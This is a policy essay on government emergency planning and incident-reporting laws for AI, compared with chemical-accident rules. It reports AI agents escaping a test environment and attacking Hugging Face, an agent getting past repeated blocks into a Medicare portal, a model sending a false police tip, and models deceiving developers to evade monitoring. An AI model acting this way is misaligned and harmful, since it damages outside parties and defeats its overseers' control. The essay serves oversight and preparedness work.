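European law requires governments to have emergency plans for chemical accidents. Plans for an AI emergency are much less developed. As of late 2026, China lists AI as a hazard in its national emergency plan, and the United States has asked a new task force for recommendations by about February 2027. The United Kingdom relies on crisis arrangements that it built for other emergencies. None of the three appears to have published an AI plan with the contents that Annex IV of the Seveso III Directive requires for chemical sites, such as who may activate the plan.

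### China

The Chinese government released a new National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the plan lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, among hazards that need "mass monitoring and prevention". They take this as a sign that officials are seriously considering AI catastrophes. That is plausible, since President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI two months later. But deciding who would respond to an AI incident, and how, is much harder than listing it as a hazard.

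More of the detail comes from a standards body, National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which issued an emergency guide for generative AI services in September 2025. The guide follows the four phases into which Chinese law divides any emergency:

- In prevention and preparedness, a company that provides an AI service invests in its response before anything has gone wrong.
- In monitoring and early warning, it watches the service continuously. TC260 recommends automated monitoring of what users type and what the model produces.
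- In response and rescue, it acts quickly on the emergency it has identified.
- In recovery and reconstruction, it assesses how well it responded.

TC260's guide sorts incidents into ten categories, which cover AI-generated cyberattacks and model tampering, among other things, and grades them on four levels of severity. The company does most of this work, so the guide resembles a chemical operator's internal emergency plan more than an external one. Its monitoring would suit a case where a user asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, but would be less useful if a copy of the model were running on computers the company did not control.

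In early 2026 Chinese regulators had to respond at short notice to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread rapidly through the country's technology companies and local governments. An agent is an AI system that takes actions itself, such as sending emails or changing files. The national computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand its user and delete emails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor it for abnormal behaviour and shut it down if they found any. Zhang and colleagues consider the episode far short of a catastrophe. It suggests that Chinese authorities can issue warnings and restrictions quickly, at least to state-owned or state-run organisations. Private users who had downloaded the software would be harder to reach.

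Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to particular safety measures if its model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. These policies would fit into the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. This is a sensible priority, but a government also needs an external emergency plan, which mostly covers the equivalent of fire escapes.

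Safety policies could still give emergency planners a substitute for the chemical operator's safety report, but for now planners would have little to work with. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

### The United States

Mengesha and colleagues cite the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, as an example of a government updating its incident-response plans. Fifteen months later, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices for developers. NIST, the federal standards institute, called them a step toward one of the Action Plan's recommendations, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue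 voluntary SI incident practices*. Like the Chinese guide, the practices mainly cover what a company should do about its own systems.

The government's role is still under discussion. On 4 October 2026 President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Clayton's priorities include how companies report incidents and how industry and government then respond, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). At its first meeting the Force reportedly asked the president's science advisers to examine three areas of risk, which RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". A loss of control would presumably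 come under the last.

For now, officials improvise their responses to AI incidents. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026. Clayton said that the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and patch their systems. A telephone call may be enough in such a case, because the harm was limited and officials knew whose agents they were. Officials would need a plan if they could not identify the developer, or if several hospitals lost their systems at once.

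The Department of Justice also has a new AI task force. It coordinates investigations and prosecutions and is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its work may deter misuse, but prosecutors do not run emergency responses.

State governors may already have wide powers to respond to an AI emergency. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that many state emergency laws define a disaster as almost any man-made event that threatens life or property. After declaring one, a governor can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Legislators wrote these laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, and Cato worries that governors could use them against AI before there was a real emergency.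 Cato wants declarations to depend on objective, verifiable findings, so that public anxiety or a company's unverified warning would not be enough.

Cato is right that this should be settled before a crisis. Several states limited their governors' powers only after the arguments over COVID-19. In Pennsylvania, for example, voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. But independent verification takes time, and a chemical plan works partly because a shift manager's unverified call is enough to start it. A government could assemble officials and alert hospitals on a developer's warning alone, but require independent evidence before using exceptional powers.

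### The United Kingdom

The British government assesses the most serious dangers to the country in a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. It publishes a version called the National Risk Register, and the latest edition is the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). A lead government department is responsible for each risk in the assessment, and the government says in its Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 that it plans for every one of these risks through the lead departments.

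The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) distinguishes acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which cause damage gradually over many years. It classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. But the register's 95 acute risks and scenarios include several emergencies that an AI system could cause or worsen. New entries of this kind include a cyberattack on water infrastructure and a "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024. Departments must also provide evidence of how chronic risks such as AI could worsen their acute risks.

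This is a reasonable way to handle an AI-assisted cyberattack, because a department is already responsible for cyberattacks. It works less well for a loss of control, which could happen suddenly and may have no department responsible for it. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. The minister made no commitment in reply (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), but referred to AI's status as a chronic risk and to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include loss-of-control scenarios. Asked how departments coordinate their preparations for a loss of control, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described research at the government's AI Security Institute and funding of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems under control. The research may help officials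 recognise the danger, but he named no coordinating body or plan.

A loss of control is hard to list as an acute risk partly because the register needs an estimate of likelihood. Officials judge malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, and the lowest band on the scale covers chances below 0.2 percent. Nobody has a good way to place a loss of control on that scale. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the method therefore leaves out hard-to-anticipate events that advanced AI may bring. They describe a two-year horizon for emerging risks, which seems too strict for accidents because the published period for those is five years. Even so, a longer period would not make the probability easier to estimate.

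Many of the systems for responding to an emergency already exist. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report, describes the COBR Directorate, which the Cabinet Office formed in 2025 by merging its long-term resilience staff with its crisis unit. Ministers manage national emergencies through meetings called COBR. In January 2026, during severe storms, the Cabinet Office sent two emergency alerts to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. It could presumably send such alerts whatever the cause of an emergency, if the telephone networks still worked.

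The UK government may also have plans for AI that the public cannot see. An update on its response to the COVID-19 Inquiry refers to internal operational plans for each catastrophic risk, which divide the work between the Cabinet Office and the lead department. The government is also revising its classified crisis plans, known as the War Books, for the first time since 2004, according to Defence Online (2026). One of these plans could cover AI, but hospitals and water companies could not prepare for their part in a plan they had not seen.

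### How the arrangements compare with Annex IV

The table compares the three countries' arrangements with the main entries that Annex IV requires in an external plan, and with the duty to test the plan. "Unclear" means that a government may have an arrangement it has not made public.

| Requirement for a chemical plan | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone may start the plan | Companies grade incidents on four levels; the official trigger is unclear | No federal AI plan yet; governors may have general emergency powers | General crisis arrangements; no known trigger for AI |
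| Someone detects the emergency and raises the alarm | Companies monitor their services; the national computer emergency team issues warnings | Developers; the Super Intelligence Force is working on a reporting process | Unclear; the AI Security Institute researches warning signs |
| Someone coordinates the response | The general emergency system; the lead agency for AI is unclear | Unclear; the Force coordinates AI strategy | A lead department with the COBR Directorate; the lead for loss of control is unclear |
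| Resources are ready | Companies' own preparations; public resources for AI are unclear | Unclear | 23 general response capabilities |
| Someone informs the public | Unclear | Voluntary guidance for developers; the government's role is unclear | The Cabinet Office can send emergency alerts |
| Authorities test the plan | Unclear | No federal AI plan to test yet | A pandemic exercise, and a home defence exercise due in 2027 |

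The British column looks the most complete, but most of its entries are general emergency arrangements. These would help people who had lost water or power, but would be less useful for finding out what an AI system was doing or for stopping it.

In all three countries, detection depends heavily on developers. Laws in the European Union and some American states set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but a report is useful only if the authority receiving it can act on it. Mengesha and colleagues make this point about reporting laws in general, which assume that a government can work out who is responsible and contain the damage but don't specify how it will acquire those abilities.

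### Proposals for loss of control

The case for a dedicated plan has come mainly from researchers concerned about loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, divides the problem into detection, escalation and containment, and finds weaknesses in each.

Governments and developers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs would be best. They depend largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. There are no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Containment may fail if an AI system has gained significant control over resources before anyone notices.

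These weaknesses make each other worse. At an ammonia store, the shift manager can see or smell that a pipe has failed and knows whom to call. An engineer at an AI company might find only a few unexplained actions in a log. If nobody has agreed what such a record means, she may spend a day checking it before telling her manager, who may take another day to decide whether to tell the government. The best chance of containment could pass in that time, even if neither of them is hiding anything.

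Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, with criteria for detecting it. They also want developers to write and rehearse escalation procedures, and governments to consider mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection. The shared definition is the most urgent for an external plan, because without one a developer and an authority could disagree in good faith about whether the plan applied. It also needs to be more concrete than RAND's own definition, which covers situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an AI system, because a duty officer has no quick way to measure adequacy. She could act on a more specific criterion, such as a model running on computers that its developer cannot switch off.

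In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank, called for better emergency preparedness in *Preparing for AI security incidents* (September 2025). According to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary, the report covers incidents including disruption of critical infrastructure and misuse by malicious actors. The report's subtitle, *Improving emergency preparedness with the UK AI bill and beyond*, ties its proposals partly to legislation. Legislation is a sensible choice, because a government that relies on goodwill may not get planning information from the company that most needs a plan. But ministers have been cautious about a bill. Narayan said in March 2026 that the government would legislate where there was evidence of serious gaps.

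Evidence of that kind is hard to produce before an accident, but it may be easier to show that nobody has the job of responding to one.

### Capability-based planning

Mengesha and colleagues consider the existing studies too narrow. They say the work by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, like an earlier assessment of American federal capability, examines one class of threat in depth and leaves out the rest. They offer a method for identifying the abilities a government would need across many different AI crises.

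The method begins with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyber threats. For each class, the planners choose three either-or questions, which they call axes. The axes for loss of control are whether few or many people have access to the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves. The three questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and the planners look for a scenario to fit each one.

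This is meant to stop planners from writing the same scenario eight times. American officials once based a national list of emergency capabilities on fifteen scenarios, twelve of them about terrorism, so the list leaned heavily toward terrorism. Choosing the axes in advance lets other people see where the bias might be, though it does not remove it. Four classes with eight combinations each would make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so some combinations apparently have no scenario.

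Next comes a list of 65 government capabilities. Each pairs an action with something to act on, such as containing a deployed model or containing the computers it runs on. A rater then takes one capability and one scenario and answers five questions, writing down reasons before giving scores:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable (D): could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
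- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it?
- Effectiveness (E): how much would it change the outcome, from 1 to 3?
- Externalities (X): how much harm would using it do to others, from 1 to 3?

The first three have yes-or-no answers, and the scenario itself has a severity (S) from 1 to 3. Raters also decide when the government would act, choosing the earliest moment at which the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target. The timing matters because cutting off a model is more effective early on, when officials are less likely to know that they should.

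A decision rule then turns the ratings into priorities. Three of the rules are:

No-regret: A = yes, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

Decisive-only: E = 3 and X ≤ 2

Worst-case: N = yes, E ≥ 2 and S = 3

For each capability, the planners calculate the share of scenarios that satisfy the rule. In an invented example, officials could cut off a model that hospitals use. In one scenario of the highest severity, only the cut-off would end the crisis, but it would cause patients lasting harm. The ratings are A = yes, N = yes, E = 3, X = 3 and S = 3. The capability passes the worst-case rule but fails the other two because of the harm to patients. If the hospitals had a tested way of working without the model, X might fall to 1 and the capability would pass all three. Planners could therefore find that the best way to prepare for shutting down a model is to set up a backup procedure in a hospital.

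The method's main attraction is that none of these rules requires an estimate of how likely each scenario is. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that likelihood still comes in indirectly. If every scenario counts equally, adding five more cyberattacks to the library makes the capabilities for dealing with cyberattacks look more important. Planners therefore have to argue about which scenarios belong in the library instead of about probabilities, which may be easier to do in public, though the question is not obviously easier to settle.

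In the pilot, mobilising institutions and taking joint action with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Under that rule, the score for mobilising institutions fell to 0.04, while the score for containing a deployed model rose to 0.32, the highest of any measure. If these scores are shares of 28 scenarios, they correspond to one scenario and nine, so changing a single rating could double the first score or reduce it to zero.

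The pilot also compared what each class of crisis demanded with what a government could improvise. The gap was 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, against 38 percent for biological threats and 36 percent for cyber threats. The lower figures make sense because countries already have health agencies and cybersecurity centres. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had a 90 percent chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only about 28 percent of the time (0.9¹²). But raters may be too quick to call a capability indispensable, especially in a crisis nobody has seen, and a real response might need fewer.

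The evidence behind all these results is thin. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, so the pilot could have covered at most a fifth of the 1,820 assessments needed to rate every capability once in all 28 scenarios. Nobody outside the team took part, and no capability had more than two raters, too few to show whether experts would agree. The team also tried language models as raters, but says they need to be checked against experts first. Mengesha and colleagues treat their rankings as tentative, and a government should not base spending decisions on them.

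The method has two gaps that adding raters would not fix. It describes what a government needs but does not check what any particular government has. It also leaves out triggers, the same problem that Somani and colleagues found in company safety frameworks.

The most useful recommendations depend little on the ratings. Governments could choose a lead institution for each class of crisis now, and check which working relationships they already have with AI companies, their suppliers and allied regulators. Both steps are cheap, and they provide the name of the person in charge and contact details for everyone else, which an external plan needs first.

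### What exercises have tested

Britain recently tested parts of its general system in Exercise PEGASUS, its largest ever pandemic exercise. It ran over three main days and involved government departments, the devolved governments, local emergency partnerships, businesses and charities. The Cabinet Office says the initial findings informed a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, and it aims to produce a full report in winter 2026. The exercise is relevant to AI because officials would need many of the same arrangements if someone had used an AI model to help make a pathogen. It was not designed to test whether the model's developer would notice the misuse or whom the developer would tell.

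In Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, an exercise planned for 2027, ministers and hundreds of officials will spend several days rehearsing the response to hybrid attacks on the country, according to Defence Online. Hybrid attacks combine methods such as sabotage and cyberattacks but stop short of open war. The organisers could add an AI incident at little extra cost, for example by having a cloud company report a model that nobody admits to running. Officials would then have to decide whether the cause was a hostile state, a criminal or an accident, and which department should lead.

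The government also examined all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026, and for the first time had a dedicated team challenge the assessments. It says it is addressing "systemic findings" but keeps the assessment internal. The government has good reasons to withhold weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but secrecy also means that nobody outside government can tell whether the assessment covered AI or whether officials have fixed the problems they found.

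Researchers have used AI exercises to develop policy. *AI 2040*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, drew on tabletop exercises. It presents policy recommendations and a scenario in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040. Such exercises can help people think through how governments and companies might react to one another. They cannot reveal errors in an emergency plan, such as a wrong telephone number, because the participants are working out a policy and have no plan to test.

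The main proposals for companies are similar. Somani and colleagues recommend regular training in escalation procedures, and Zhang and colleagues suggest tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near misses. Companies have little reason to publish embarrassing results from their own exercises, but the chemical system offers a model of limited disclosure, in which governments report how many plans they have tested but not what went wrong in each. An AI authority could publish the number of exercises, the kinds of organisation that took part and the share of faults those organisations had since corrected. It should count discussion-based exercises and full rehearsals separately, which the chemical statistics do not.

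### A separate AI plan or a general one

The British government prepares for the common consequences of many different emergencies because nobody can predict exactly how an emergency will unfold. A family without safe tap water needs bottled water whether a pump failed or an attacker or AI system shut down the treatment works. General arrangements also get more practice than arrangements for AI alone would. In the year to summer 2026, COBR helped to manage heatwaves, storms and a meningitis outbreak. Staff who worked only on AI emergencies might wait years for one, and their contact list could go out of date in the meantime.

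Dedicated plans can also commit a government to the wrong scenario. The American list, which is weighted toward terrorism, dates from the mid-2000s, and Mengesha and colleagues say it still shapes preparations long after the threats have changed. AI is developing much faster, so a detailed plan for the systems of 2026 could be misleading within a year or two.

But a general plan works best when officials can recognise the emergency and already have the specialists to deal with its cause. Far fewer officials would recognise a loss of control of an AI system than would recognise a flood, and many of the people who understood the system would probably work for the company that had lost control of it. An AI incident could also affect the communications or software that responders use. The pilot's higher figures for loss of control are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence.

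A government can also combine general planning with plans for specific risks. Britain has a general framework, but it still writes a separate operational plan for each catastrophic risk and has a whole strategy for pandemics. Nobody there seems to think that planning for common consequences makes a pandemic plan unnecessary. If ministers believe that a loss of control of AI could be catastrophic, it is hard to see why it should not have its own plan too.

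A short AI annex to the general plan would probably be better than a separate system. It would fill in the Annex IV entries that carry over easily, such as who takes charge and what a developer's first message contains. Its specialists would have to include people who did not work for the affected company. It would also list which existing plans to start if water, power or health care failed. Officials could test a short annex in an afternoon. They could also revise it every six months, which is unlikely with a large plan.

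The annex would be weakest on action against the AI system itself, because planners would lack reliable scenarios from developers. It would also be useless until someone called the duty officer, and often only the developer would know there was a reason to call.

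## Reporting hazards and incidents to the authorities

Before anything goes wrong, public authorities need hazard information from an operator, such as what the operator has, what could happen to it and who could be harmed. This information can take months to prepare and ought to be accurate. When an incident happens, authorities need notice of it, which can be useful even if some details later prove wrong. AI laws cover notice in much more detail than hazard information. By late 2026, the main ones gave developers between one and fifteen days after discovering a serious incident to report it.

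### The Seveso duties before and after an accident

Under Seveso III, an upper-tier operator reports hazards mainly by giving the authorities a notification, a safety report and emergency-planning details before a new site starts up.

Article 16 of the directive requires the operator to inform the competent authority "as soon as practicable" after a major accident (the recitals use "immediately"), but sets no deadline in hours. As information becomes available, the operator must then describe the circumstances, the substances involved, the likely effects and the emergency measures it has taken. The first call can therefore be very short. If an investigation later changes the account, the operator must correct it.

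Governments have up to a year to report a qualifying accident to the European Commission, and the directive asks them to include near misses of particular technical interest. Chemical law therefore separates the urgent warning from the record that other operators learn from. AI laws tend to use one report for both purposes, which makes it harder to choose a sensible deadline.

### California's SB 53

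The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The act recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or removes a copy, and this results in death or injury.
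- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

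All of these except deception require harm to have happened already. A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody had yet been harmed. Chemical emergency plans can take effect before anyone is hurt, but SB 53 would often give planners notice too late to prevent the first injuries.

The deadline drops to 24 hours if the developer finds that people are in immediate danger of death or serious injury. But the developer may send this report to any appropriate authority, such as the police, instead of OES. Unless the police passed on the news, the state's emergency planners might not hear of the danger until the developer reported to them, which it could lawfully do two weeks later.

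The act requires OES's form to ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not require the form to ask whether the incident is ongoing or who is in danger, which are probably the first things a duty officer would want to know. OES could add both questions without new legislation.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a "large" frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty for one violation is therefore less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

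SB 53 also requires some hazard information in advance. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers to a single secure portal for both these summaries and incident reports.

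The summaries are valuable because a company may use a model internally for months before outsiders know that it exists. But they are a poor substitute for a chemical safety report, because a developer does not have to describe who could be harmed or what help it would need, and OES has no duty to write an emergency plan from what it receives.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that both laws set a shorter reporting deadline than California's, at 72 hours, but define an incident in essentially the same way. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The paper also finds that no breakout so far, in which an AI agent leaves its test environment and reaches outside systems, has clearly met the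 definition. If that is right, the 72-hour deadline would not clearly have applied to any of them.

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. The voluntary federal practices published that month also provide a channel for reporting near misses. A company that ignored these requests might anger the White House, but it is not clear what penalty it would face.

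The European Union's AI Act requires both advance information and incident reports. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the threshold for "systemic risk", which the act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. It must then report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for these incident reports. Signatories also give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards around the time of its release. This report is the closest existing counterpart to a chemical safety report, although its main purpose is to help a regulator judge the model rather than to help organise an emergency response.

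| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline after discovery | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | OES |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Any appropriate authority |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | State authorities |
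| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |

The European deadlines are shortest where harm could still spread. Companies have ten days to report a death, perhaps because it can take time to establish whether a model was involved, whereas a failing power grid needs attention at once. European fines can also be much larger than American ones, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

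The American and European definitions both faced a hard case in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California officials said the attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta think it unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all. The attack did not kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure, and the Commission's guidance, which counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, is not binding.

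The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which draws on a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, describes a choice between defining incidents by damage and defining them by concern. Requiring reports only after damage occurs misses early warnings, but requiring them for every concern can overwhelm officials. The Future Society favours requiring reports of severe incidents and letting companies report near misses voluntarily. GovAI would make near-miss reporting mandatory and include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI has the better case for breakouts, because companies have little reason to report their most embarrassing failures voluntarily.

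### Proposals for 48 hours and 24 hours

In November 2026 California's governor published recommendations for strengthening the state's law. The news organisation CalMatters reports that they would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state should also expand incident reporting. The legislature would have to pass these changes. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting". The expansion may matter more than the shorter deadline, since a Hugging Face attack that falls outside the definition of a critical safety incident has no reporting deadline.

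Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, proposes a different trigger for reporting. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident.

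Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help an unskilled attacker disable a water company's control system. If an untrained customer gets the model to provide that help, that weakens the claim, and the developer must report it within a day, even if the water supply is never interrupted. The agency could then coordinate containment, investigate the cause and require other developers to improve their safeguards. This is much closer to the chemical approach than SB 53 is, because an authority learns of the danger before anyone is harmed.

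The weakness is that the developer writes the claims, and a vague argument would give it fewer events to report than a precise one. The agency would therefore need power to reject vague arguments. Ortega's proposal is also limited to systems released to the public, so as written it would miss the many breakouts of 2026 that happened during testing or internal use.

### The agent that reached a Medicare portal

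In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reached non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal held aggregate data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the first access to 18 June. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, but the June date fits other coverage of the 84-day delay before OpenAI emailed the agency.

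| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent first reaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has an internal record of the incident by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency reports the incident to the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 89 |
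| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 96 |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes the incident public | 98 |

The August date and the reading of the email come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

None of the American deadlines would clearly have applied, because nobody died or was injured. But if every deadline had covered the incident and had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 13 August under a 24-hour rule, 14 August under a 48-hour rule and 15 August under a 72-hour rule. The European five-day deadline would have expired on 17 August, and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

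Any of the deadlines would have helped, but 55 days passed before the August record, so even the strictest, 24 hours, would have brought notice on day 56. A 15-day deadline would have brought it only two weeks later. If lawmakers had instead counted the deadline from the moment of access, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 21 June, when OpenAI apparently did not know there was anything to report.

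Late discovery was a problem in other cases too. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and that the police received notice in early October, so most of the delay came before a reporting deadline counted from discovery would have started to run. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI, the company said after the Hugging Face attack that it learned what its agents had done only when Hugging Face told it. The attack had lasted about two and a half days.

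A reporting deadline that runs from the discovery of an incident can reward a company for not looking for incidents. A developer that checks its agents' activity every day will find more incidents, and have to report more, than one that checks every three months. To prevent this, a law could set a time limit for developers to review the records of agents that can reach the internet, and treat a failure to review them as a violation in itself.

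American nuclear rules time the declaration of an emergency from when the evidence is available. A plant must be able to assess and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of its instruments showing that it has crossed a set threshold, and then notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes. AI developers could not copy this directly because nobody has agreed on which readings should count, but an agent's repeated attempts to get past a block would be a reasonable place to start. The Medicare agent was blocked repeatedly before it reached the files.

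The victim may not notice an incident either. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that the government's systems failed to detect the access and that the prime minister wanted the investigation to find out why.

### Days compared with minutes

Even a 24-hour deadline would be too long to be useful in a toxic release. A light wind of three metres per second carries gas 0.4 miles in under four minutes and 3 miles in about 27 minutes. In West, Texas, the explosion came about twenty minutes after the first emergency call. The delay before Bhopal's public siren was two hours, a twelfth of that deadline.

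Chemical-accident plans rely more on a telephone call agreed in advance than on any statutory deadline. An AI law that sets only a deadline for a written report leaves out the fastest part of the chemical system.

Not all AI incidents need to be reported that quickly. An extra day's delay in the Medicare case would probably have done little harm, because the data were not particularly sensitive. The Hugging Face attack shows more clearly why speed can matter. Notice 24 hours after it began would have left about a day and a half to intervene, but by 72 hours the attack was already over. An agent shutting down a hospital's systems could do serious harm within an hour, even if the law required notice by the next day.

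### The case against very short deadlines

A short deadline can produce too many reports. A company with 24 hours to decide whether an event qualifies will report doubtful cases to be safe, especially if the definition is vague. Officials then have to find the dangerous incident among many harmless ones. California's attorney general says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A staffed office could read 80 reports from one company without much trouble, but it would have a harder time if every unsafe chatbot answer counted as a near miss. That is a reason to define near misses by what a model reached or could have damaged.

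Early reports may also be wrong. Services Australia said the Medicare agent had written files to an internal server, and investigators were still examining that claim when the case became public. A false report could lead a hospital to disconnect a system that was working properly. But waiting for certainty also has drawbacks. OpenAI later apologised to Australia and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Developers can correct early mistakes because SB 53 lets them amend their reports, as Seveso III requires operators to do.

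Liability is the hardest of these objections. Hoefer points out that a candid report may state what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which would help someone suing or prosecuting the company. In the complaint, the attorney general uses OpenAI's admission about the 80 incidents against the company and accuses it of withholding details from investigators. OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that it had engaged constructively and that every major AI laboratory had found the same problem. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude from this that the first report should contain as little as possible.

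GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. A narrow version seems best. The state could agree not to use a prompt first report as evidence against the company, but could still punish late reports and prove negligence from other records. Full immunity would go too far, because a developer could avoid responsibility for a careless test by reporting it quickly.

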